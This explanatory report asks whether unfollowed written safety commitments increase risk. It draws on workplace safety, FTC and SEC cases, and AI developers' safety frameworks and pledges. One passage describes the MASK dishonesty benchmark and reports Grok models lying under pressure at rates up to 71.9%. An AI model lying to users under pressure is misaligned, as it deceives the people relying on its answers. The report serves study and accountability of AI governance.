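# When written safety commitments that are not followed increase rather than reduce risk

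## What a written safety commitment is and how it can go unmet

A written safety commitment is a recorded statement that an organization will or will not take a particular action for the sake of safety. Hospitals put these commitments in staff manuals, and mining companies put them in work procedures. Since 2023, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have published them in documents about the dangers of their most capable models. Staff read the commitments to learn what they have to do. Overseers, such as boards, regulators, auditors, customers and journalists, rely on them to judge or check the organization.

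Organizations do not always follow the safety standards they write. This report tests the claim that a standard an organization writes but does not follow can leave people worse off than no standard at all. *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) gives one reason to believe it. Plans and risk assessments often allow work to begin because people see the document and believe that somebody has dealt with the hazard, when nobody has. The paper calls a document with this effect an "enabling device". It is a theoretical paper and does not measure how often this happens.

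A mining accident in Ontario shows how hard it is to judge whether an unfollowed safety rule increased risk. The mining company Falconbridge had a written rule that someone must check at least every two hours on any miner working alone without radio contact. *Trap to Avoid*, an HR Insider advice page for personnel managers, recounts how a rock struck a lone miner 1,768 metres underground. He had no radio, stemmed the bleeding with a lamp cord, and waited more than three hours for help. The Northern Miner's *Falco fined for safety violation* reports that government investigators concluded the check never happened because nobody had identified him as working alone. Falconbridge pleaded guilty and paid a $75,000 fine. It isn't obvious that the rule made the miner worse off. Without it he might have waited just as long, unless he or his foreman would then have insisted on a radio.

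### Where AI safety frameworks came from

In July 2023 several AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including a promise to test whether their models could copy themselves. On September 19 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). This was the first safety framework, a published document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, had advised Anthropic on the text. A week later METR described the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR hoped that adopting such a policy would reliably signal that a developer would notice when further scaling had become too dangerous, and would react. It also expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough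 on their own.

Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea of responsible scaling policies with METR and later joined Anthropic, describes their original aims in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The policies were meant to make companies work faster on safeguards, to test practices that regulators could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. In Karnofsky's account, none of this required ironclad promises, because a company would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it had itself linked to safe development. If that is right, much of the benefit depends on somebody noticing when the company falls short.

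OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. By then California had passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

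### The parts of a commitment

Many of the promises in these frameworks are if-then commitments. Karnofsky gave the general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay its work if they are not ready. The first RSP contains a complete example, in which Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI safety levels" and made a six-part promise about what it would do before it trained or deployed a model of the third level, ASL-3.

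| Part | Anthropic's ASL-3 commitment of September 2023 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or succeeds at half of a set of tasks that test for autonomous self-replication |
| Promised action | Security that makes it unlikely that criminals or other non-state attackers could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), plus strong safeguards against misuse; a pause if these are not ready |
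| Deadline | Security before training such a model, misuse safeguards before deploying it |
| Evidence of completion | Expert testers try to get dangerous help from the model and fail; a named officer reports to the board each quarter and lists any deficiencies |
| Escape clause | An "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent; Anthropic would consult governments first |
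| Rule for amendment | The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a second governing body; changes appear in the document before they take effect |

The trigger works only if somebody checks whether the model has reached it. Anthropic therefore promised to test every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power needed to reach the same ability without improvements in training methods. It aimed to have the tests give a warning at a point sixfold below the level it considered dangerous. The effective compute of a model just under the warning line could then grow fourfold and still be below the dangerous level, so the next test should catch it in time. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques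 could not predict such margins with confidence.

Falconbridge's rule had a clear action and deadline, but its trigger failed because nobody had the job of recording who was alone.

An escape clause specifies in advance when an organization may set aside its commitment, so an organization that invokes the clause on those terms has kept its word. Under METR's conditions, a developer that continues scaling because its competitors are reckless should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe. An organization can also change the clause's terms. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), recount that Anthropic widened its clause in the second version of its policy to cover any competitor about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The wider clause was in a footnote, and many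 readers seem to have kept treating the promise to pause as binding.

The amendment rule is easy to overlook, but AI companies often use it. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, 2026 is the ninth in less than three years.

### Five ways of falling short

A commitment goes unmet if the organization does not take the stated action when it is due. This can happen in five ways, each illustrated below with an invented example.

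- Open breach: the organization does not do what it promised, and outsiders can see as much. *A chemical plant promises an outside inspection before every restart, skips one, and announces the restart in a press release.*
- Silent lapse: the promised action stops and nobody outside hears about it. *A ferry company promises monthly evacuation drills, the officer who ran them retires, and no one holds another.*
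- A reading that avoids the duty: the organization interprets its own words so that they do not apply. *An AI developer promises safety tests before any "release" and decides that a preview for 50,000 paying customers is not a release.*
- Rewriting before the duty falls due: the organization changes the text in time to avoid a breach. *A laboratory promises new air filters by July 1 and deletes the date from its policy on June 20.*
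- Vagueness: the wording is so loose that nobody can tell whether the organization has complied. *A drone maker promises "appropriate safeguards where feasible".*

Real cases often fall between these categories. Anthropic published a list of its own shortfalls when it replaced its first policy in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, which was a very small breach. The company responded by lengthening the interval to six months, on the ground that rushing makes tests worse. It had also replaced some of the tests for autonomy without amending the policy, although the text could be read as requiring an amendment. Anthropic judged that all of the shortfalls posed minimal risk.

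A change in May 2025 is harder to classify. Anthropic amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, and in the same month it put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time. It looks as if Anthropic rewrote the standard just before having to meet it, but Karnofsky reports that people had disagreed all along about whether the standard required protection even against technically skilled employees with authorized access to the weights. Whether the amendment looked like a weakening or a clarification therefore depended on how someone had read the original standard.

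Vagueness belongs on the list because overseers may rely on a vague commitment as much as on a precise one, even though nobody can identify when a vague commitment fell due. Vague commitments are also common. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and concluded that loose wording makes it difficult to establish whether companies have kept their commitments. A simple count of broken commitments therefore favours companies that write vague ones. Anthropic, for example, could discover that it had missed a deadline by three days only because its commitment specified "3 months".

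Undisclosed lapses are the hardest to count. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outsiders have done little to assess whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because there are no standardized external audits.

### Worse than what?

An unmet commitment can increase risk compared with one alternative but not another. The natural comparisons are with no commitment, a more modest commitment that the organization keeps, and the same commitment kept in full.

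Suppose a factory's written rules require a daily check of its gas alarm, but the staff are stretched and check it only every ten days, so a dead alarm can go unnoticed for ten days. Without any rule, they would check it by habit about once a month. They could have followed a weekly rule, and would have. The unmet daily rule is then safer than no rule (ten days against about thirty), but more dangerous than a weekly rule (ten days against seven) and far more dangerous than actually checking every day.

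The comparison with having no rule reverses if the workers have portable gas detectors but leave them in their lockers because a notice on the wall promises a daily check. Without the notice, they would have carried the detectors. The notice therefore makes them less safe, even though the staff check the alarm exactly as often as before. Judging whether an unmet commitment increased risk requires knowing what other people did because they believed it, as well as how many checks were missed.

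Two American hospitals allow a rare real-world comparison between a safety programme on paper and a similar one in use. In *BHC Northwest Psychiatric Hospital, LLC v. Secretary of Labor* (2020), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed a citation against Brooke Glen, a 146-bed psychiatric hospital in Pennsylvania, for failing to protect its staff from violent patients. The hospital's written policies required a debriefing after each incident, but staff often did not hold one. The system for summoning help depended on walkie-talkies that staff lacked or that frequently did not work. The hospital had a slide presentation on workplace violence but could not show how, or whether, employees had ever had access to it. The Department of Labor had also cited Arbour-HRI, a smaller hospital with the same owner and the same slides. An administrative judge heard both cases, found that Arbour-HRI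 was carrying out its policies, and cancelled its citation on the same day that she upheld Brooke Glen's. The appeals court let that result stand.

The case is good evidence that practice can differ greatly under nearly the same written policies, but it doesn't show whether Brooke Glen's staff would have been more or less safe with no policies at all. The hospital's recorded rate of patient aggression had fallen from 11.85 incidents per 1,000 patient days in 2014 to 4.41 in 2016, when the average across the owner's hospitals was between 8 and 10. The judge distrusted these figures because staff were not required to report many of the assaults.

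Full compliance is not always the safest option. METR warned in 2023 that scaling policies might "fail to reduce risk — or even increase it", because cautious developers who kept their promises could slow down and be overtaken by careless ones. When an organization doubts it can carry out a commitment, the most useful comparison is usually with a more modest one. Williams and Freund made that comparison when they assessed Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its promise to pause. On balance, they preferred candour about constraints to a commitment the company would not follow in practice.

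### Risk to the public and risk to the organization

The word "risk" is also ambiguous. An unmet commitment can endanger people, including the organization's own staff, and can also expose the organization to fines, lawsuits and a damaged reputation. Writers on compliance tend to mean the risk to the organization. HR Insider, for example, warns employers that a procedure nobody follows can add to their liability, because a court may judge them by their own written procedure when no exact legal rule applies.

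Removing an unmet commitment can reduce an employer's legal risk without making workers safer. After the Brooke Glen decision, the law firm Ogletree Deakins, which represents employers, published *No Good Deed Goes Unpunished* (2020). It advised clients to look through their safety procedures for ambitious but unnecessary steps that they had not implemented, and to consider removing them. It also warned that an employer who fails to implement necessary steps may break the law. This advice is sensible for a client, but deleting a sentence about debriefings doesn't make a nurse on the ward safer, and if the client misjudges which steps are unnecessary, she loses a protection that someone might have enforced.

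Legal exposure can also benefit the public. An employer who fears a penalty has a reason to buy walkie-talkies that work, although Brooke Glen's penalty was only $12,471. And an unmet commitment can endanger others without harming the organization, as when the workers in the gas example leave their detectors behind and no regulator ever visits. Showing that unmet commitments are bad for organizations is therefore not enough to show that they are bad for safety.

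A written commitment that is not followed could increase risk through four mechanisms. The first is liability. Courts and regulators hold an organization to its own words, which may lead it to comply or to put less in writing. The second is internal distortion, in which staff respond to a demanding text by satisfying only its letter, or feel pressure to conclude that a model has not reached the threshold that triggers the commitment. Karnofsky describes this kind of pressure on risk assessment at Anthropic. The third is lost credibility, because overseers who have watched one promise fail discount the next, even if it is sincere. The fourth is false assurance, in which people believe a risk is under control because of a document that does not describe what is actually done.

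Overseers can be falsely reassured by a written safety commitment only while they believe it is being followed, and they lose trust over a failure only once they know about it. An undisclosed lapse can therefore cause false assurance at first and a loss of trust later, when someone discovers it.

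## How often AI companies' published commitments have gone unmet

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check so far. It scored all sixteen companies that signed the commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments cover testing models for dangers, sharing safety information, protecting model weights, paying outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated images and sound, publishing reports on new models, researching risks to society, and applying AI to large social problems.

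The researchers used the wording of these commitments to split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company reports its model's limitations. They looked for evidence in what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers put much of it down to the commitments' vague wording.

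The average score was 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft tied for the highest score, 83%, and Apple had the lowest, 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues revised some scores in the conference version of the paper, lowering Anthropic's to 80% and Microsoft's to 73%. The overall average rose slightly, to 53% in the text and 54% in the abstract. That version also gives two averages for weight security, 17% and 22.9%. The higher one can't be right if eleven companies scored zero, because no company satisfied more than two of the three indicators.

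The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, did much better than the other ten companies, averaging 74% against 41% in the conference version.

### What a zero means

A company scored zero on an indicator when the researchers found no public evidence that it had done what it promised. Only one of the eight commitments, the one about reports on new models, required companies to publish anything. A company could therefore guard its weights well and still score zero because it published nothing about how it did so. It might have a good reason for that, since details of a security system can help a thief. The 17% is a poor guide to how safe the weights are, but a better one to how much an overseer could have learned from what the companies published.

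The need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse the zeros, though. For each of the three weight-security indicators, at least one company published enough to earn the point. Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme against insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments with controlled access. The other companies could probably have disclosed as much without helping anyone break in.

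A positive score also doesn't necessarily mean that a company met its commitment, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. Meta earned the child-protection point because it works with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Companies that make no image or audio models passed the watermarking indicators automatically, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92%, compared with 84% among the companies that do make such models. Excluding watermarking would lower the overall average from 52% to about 46%. Excluding weight security instead, because some signatories hardly develop models, would raise it to about 56%.

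The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed the companies' behavior. All sixteen companies report what their models can do, but they would presumably do that anyway to sell the models.

People who cite the study can easily lose these distinctions. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites what appears to be this study as evidence that companies "inconsistently fulfilled" their voluntary commitments and did worst on securing model weights. That may be true, but the study can't establish it because it measured only what companies disclosed.

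### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

Later reviewers have mostly assessed how good companies' safety practices are rather than whether the companies kept their commitments. Stelling and colleagues, for instance, graded the content of twelve safety frameworks and calculated that a company adopting the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

For the Future of Life Institute's broader *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute gave them evidence collected up to June 3, 2026, most of it public, and survey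 answers from five of the companies. Each expert graded the domains they knew and chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | D |
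| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The experts graded safety frameworks on what companies had written, and risk assessment on the testing they had done. Each company's grades in these two domains differ by at most one step. This suggests that companies with better documents also do more testing, although the experts' general impression of each company could have influenced both grades.

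The index is limited as evidence about broken promises, because a D can mean either that a company promised little and kept its word or that it promised a lot and didn't follow through. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report about themselves. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the experts are prominent advocates. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalizes developers who release their models' weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls.

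Checking whether a company kept a particular promise requires comparing what it wrote with what it did. The cases below are organized by the five ways of falling short.

### An open breach: xAI's honesty threshold

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, broke its own rule within about a week of publishing it. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August 20, makes deployment of a model conditional on "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. In one item, the model has to say whether living woolly mammoths can be found at San Diego Zoo, and also answer a tourist's question about mammoths while playing a marketing assistant for the zoo.

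The next week xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming. In the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which describes the model and its test results, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% but did not mention the threshold. It wrote that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. Elsewhere in the card, it acknowledged that the model could be used for general chat.

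AI Lab Watch, a watchdog run by Zach Stein-Perlman, pointed out the breach in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* and argued that the threshold applied "full stop", whatever the model's purpose. The framework is a little looser than that. In its final section, xAI wrote that it would balance various factors when deciding on deployment, and that the benefits of some types of release might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. xAI could have argued that a coding model was one of these types, but it didn't, so this looks like an open breach.

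Anyone could compare the two documents and see the breach, but few people did. The Information covered it about a month later and described it as previously unreported.

The breach probably did not make anyone less safe. AI Lab Watch considered the threshold almost meaningless even when a model met it. It argued that MASK has little to do with whether a model would pursue dangerous goals of its own, and that a 50% limit would be far too lenient anyway. xAI kept the same limit in its replacement policy, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025).

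Later Grok models have come in just under the limit. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher based on the work of a watchdog called the Midas Project, reports a dishonesty rate of 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. Microsoft's model page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists a rate of 47% for that model when it reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. xAI's threshold does not specify which of these rates counts.

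xAI has also been late with its documents. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, although, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, it had promised at the Seoul summit to be transparent about its risk assessments. A model card followed in August. The framework itself also came out that month, six months after the deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul and about three months after the date that xAI had given in a draft.

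### A silent lapse: OpenAI's superalignment compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Later that month Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never come close to receiving the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests.

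OpenAI responded that it was integrating the team's work more deeply into the rest of its research. Its pledge of a fifth over four years need not mean a fifth in the first year, and the four years do not end until July 2027. OpenAI also has far more computing power than it had in mid-2023, so it may since have used the promised amount on this kind of research. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI did not promise to report how much it used. They learned about the shortfall only because former team members talked about it.

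That makes the case unusual. Most silent lapses presumably involve a duty that nobody resigns over.

### Convenient readings: Google's model reports

Disputes over Google's commitments are about what counts as a new model. In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish a report, including the safety tests it had run, on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. In late March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without one. There was little doubt that the promise covered this model, since Google advertised that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", as Fortune (2025) reported.

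Google's head of product for Gemini told a reporter on April 3 that the company had not published a model card because it considered the model an "experimental" release, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Google published a six-page card later that month. One governance expert told Fortune that the card's information on safety testing was "meager". Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate", and promised a fuller technical report once the final version of the model was generally available.

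In August, 60 British parliamentarians took up the complaint, signing an open letter that accused Google DeepMind of violating its pledges. PauseAI organized the letter, according to an online post about TIME's report, *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. Google DeepMind told Fortune (2025) that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

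The White House commitment has no deadline, so Google can argue that it was slow but did not break the commitment. But the public could use the model from the first day, when a report on its risks would have been most useful. If "experimental" releases don't count, a company can choose when its duty to report begins by deciding when to drop that label.

The second dispute is harder to settle. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer reasoning. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher quotes Google's safety framework as requiring new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". An increase of 53 percentage points seems material.

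When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations, described in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), applied. Asked again, Google said that it had also carried out additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026), a trade press report, offers some support for this, since it describes the upgraded Deep Think as the technical foundation of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

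If Google did run the additional tests, it may have complied with its duty to evaluate the model without publishing anything outsiders could check. It had been more open about the Gemini 2.5 version of the feature, publishing a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) in August 2025.

A watchdog alleged that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards its framework required for its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied with the law.

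### Rewriting in time: Anthropic's ASL-4 promise and the pause pledges

In its first policy, Anthropic promised that by the time it reached safety level ASL-3, it would define the next level, ASL-4. The definition would include the capabilities that would place a model at ASL-4 and the tests that would give early warning of them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, its policy contained general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests.

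Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated. In October 2024 it had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards and dropped the requirement to define the next level in advance. It also pointed out that its board must approve every change. On this account there was no breach, because Anthropic had withdrawn the promise seven months before it could have fallen due. Still, anyone relying on the promise would have had trouble learning that it was gone, because Anthropic's main list of changes did not mention the removal. It appeared only in a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page.

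The amendment about sophisticated insiders, described earlier, came much closer to the deadline. Anthropic made it on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. This timing makes it more likely that the company had found it couldn't comply, even given the old disagreement about what the standard covered.

The most important promises that companies have rewritten are their pledges to pause. The Future of Life Institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger levels. Anthropic replaced its pledge with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The index's experts judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions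 of its framework. The index has less detail on Meta.

The institute writes in its summary that "reviewers" think these retreats have "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In the main text, this is the judgement of one expert and is only about Anthropic.

### Commitments too vague to break

Several of the White House commitments are too vague to test, including promises to advance privacy, protect children and empower trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues had to invent their own criteria for these, and questioned whether such high-level commitments mean anything. They credited only two of the sixteen companies with empowering their trust and safety teams. One was Inflection, which scored only 37% overall. OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, received no credit for this commitment.

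A different team could have read the same text correctly, chosen different criteria, and reached the opposite result. Whether a company passes or fails these indicators is not much evidence about its honesty.

### Kept commitments and the lists of broken ones

Companies have also kept some demanding commitments. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed them. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the US government's AI Safety Institute direct access to their models for testing, and both tested their models against every category of risk the White House had listed. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 White House indicators. Google published a safety report for Gemini 3 Pro and a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each in the month the model launched.

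None of this attracted much attention, which makes it hard to estimate from published lists how often commitments go unmet. The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard, for example, tracks changes to the major AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. It has no entry for a company that quietly does what it promised, so it is not a reliable basis for estimating how often companies keep their promises.

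The lists also miss failures. Gallagher sorts the Midas Project's findings into evading the rules, ignoring them and changing them, which correspond to convenient readings, open breaches and rewriting. Silent lapses and vague commitments are absent, probably because a watchdog that works from public documents can rarely detect silent lapses or prove anything about vague commitments. The lists therefore leave out most successes and an unknown number of failures, and it isn't clear which omission is larger.

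Openness also exposes a company to criticism. AI Lab Watch could catch xAI exceeding its own limit only because xAI had published the test result. DeepSeek cannot be criticized for violating its framework because it has never published one.

Watchdogs also have to interpret what they find, and they tend to choose the stricter reading. Gallagher, like AI Lab Watch, treats xAI's threshold as an absolute ban and does not mention the clause about weighing benefits. Several of the groups also campaign on AI. PauseAI, for example, compiled the timeline of Google's alleged violation and organized the letter about it. The facts in these accounts mostly match the companies' own documents, but the groups chose which facts to look for.

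### The follow-through rate

A follow-through rate is the share of commitments an organization keeps, or the share of occasions on which it does what it promised. Calculating one requires knowing how many times a commitment came due and whether the organization met it each time. For most AI commitments, nobody outside the companies knows either.

The Seoul summit is an exception. The original signatories had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their frameworks. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve published frameworks. All came from the twenty companies that eventually signed, so 60% of signatories had followed through. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that two of the other eight, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed under its former name, Zhipu), had not published a framework.

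This is about the easiest kind of commitment to keep, since a company only has to post a document online. The compliance rate is probably no higher for commitments that require a company to delay a product or use a fifth of its computing power, though companies may take more care over promises that people are watching.

Even for a precise commitment, the compliance rate can depend on which scores are counted. xAI released three of the models discussed above after adopting its honesty threshold. Grok Code Fast 1 failed, while Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 Thinking passed, so xAI complied two times out of three. If the relevant score for Grok 4 Fast is the one without reasoning, xAI complied one time out of three.

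A simple count also gives every failure the same weight. Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, and xAI released a model 22 percentage points over its limit. Each would count as one unmet commitment, as would a company's failure to run its bioweapons tests at all.

For these reasons, the 52% average in the White House study is not a reliable estimate of how often AI companies keep their promises. Even careful companies can leave commitments unmet. Anthropic, which has the highest grade in the safety index, withdrew promises before they were due. When outsiders could establish what happened, the company had usually published a precise promise, a test result or a marked-up text that revealed it.

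Companies could produce better data without much difficulty. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what they did about each part of it and whether they would have done it anyway. They praise Anthropic in particular for keeping a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. Such a page is still the company's own account, but it gives an auditor a list of commitments to start from.

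## How an unmet statement becomes a legal liability

Most of the broken AI commitments described so far brought the companies little more than bad press, but the consequences under American law can be more serious. Apart from special statutes such as California's SB 53, no general rule requires a company to follow its own safety policy. However, a company can be liable for misleading its customers or investors, or for carelessly injuring someone, and an unfollowed policy can help prove any of these.

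### Misleading customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if a company's statement or omission is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect people's decisions about the product. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

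A company can break the law through forgetfulness. Suppose the maker of a baby monitor states on its website that it encrypts all video. An engineer switches the encryption off to fix a fault and forgets to switch it back on. The statement was true when the company wrote it, but it now misleads parents who read it.

In 2019, the FTC decided a similar case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The firm's website claimed that it took part in Privacy Shield, which set rules for transferring personal data from the European Union to the United States. The FTC found it deceptive to leave that claim up after the firm's certification lapsed in 2018. It also found that the firm had deceived people who took a personality survey by telling them its app would not download anything that identified them, when the app collected their Facebook user IDs. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt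 by the time of the decision and never answered the complaint, so the findings were uncontested.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, many of which allow penalties for a first violation.

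Promises about the future are harder to challenge than descriptions of current practice. "We encrypt all video" becomes false on the day the encryption stops, but nobody can show that OpenAI has broken its superalignment pledge before July 2027, unless OpenAI never meant to keep it or has plainly given it up. Many if-then commitments in safety frameworks are also promises about the future. A company that keeps displaying a promise after abandoning it is probably misleading people about its present plans, but an outsider would need to know that it had abandoned the promise.

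### Misleading investors: the SolarWinds case

Federal securities law prohibits false statements about things that would matter to a reasonable investor. To prove fraud under the best-known rule, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Under a related provision, negligence is enough. In *SEC v. SolarWinds*, the agency applied this law to a web page about security practices.

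SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their computer networks. In 2020 hackers, widely believed to work for Russian intelligence, inserted malicious code into an Orion update, which gave them potential access to thousands of the company's customers. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. Much of its case was about a "Security Statement" on the company's website.

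Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but let the SEC proceed with its claims about the Security Statement. He distinguished the Security Statement from "puffery", statements that are "too general to cause a reasonable investor to rely upon them". *Key Takeaways from the Motion to Dismiss Ruling in SEC v. SolarWinds*, a client note from the law firm Jenner & Block, goes through the ruling claim by claim. The table compares four of the statements.

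| What SolarWinds told the public | What the SEC alleged | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| It gave employees only the access they needed (Security Statement) | From 2017 to 2020 it freely gave employees administrator rights far beyond what their jobs required | Claim continues |
| "Our password best practices enforce the use of complex passwords" (Security Statement) | One product's default password was "password", and one server's was "solarwinds123" | Claim continues |
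| It "places a premium on the security of its products" (blog post) | Brown and the company knew that security was weak | Dismissed as puffery |
| It could not expect to anticipate or prevent every intrusion (warning to investors) | The warning was boilerplate that hid how serious the risks were | Dismissed, because the warning was detailed enough |

SolarWinds argued that it had written the Security Statement for customers, not investors. The judge rejected this argument because anyone could read the statement on the company's website. He also found enough reason to think that Brown knew the statement was wrong, since Brown had given internal presentations about the company's weaknesses. According to the SEC, a 2018 presentation described the company's critical assets as being in "a very vulnerable state", and a 2019 presentation called access to critical systems "inappropriate".

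SolarWinds could probably have avoided the surviving claims by telling customers only that it took passwords seriously, which the judge would presumably have treated like the blog post. The statements that caused trouble were specific claims about precautions that, according to the SEC, the company was not taking. The warning to investors, in the fourth row of the table, was also fairly specific, but it caused no trouble in this case because it described what SolarWinds couldn't do.

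At that stage of a case, a judge assumes that the accuser's facts are right, but here they turned out to be less clear. Tannenbaum and Rudawski report in *SolarWinds Dismissed* that in 2025 the SEC acknowledged that SolarWinds had assigned access by role and enforced password complexity during the period in question. The server with the password "solarwinds123" may have been an exception to a rule the company mostly followed. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the case for good, and SolarWinds paid nothing.

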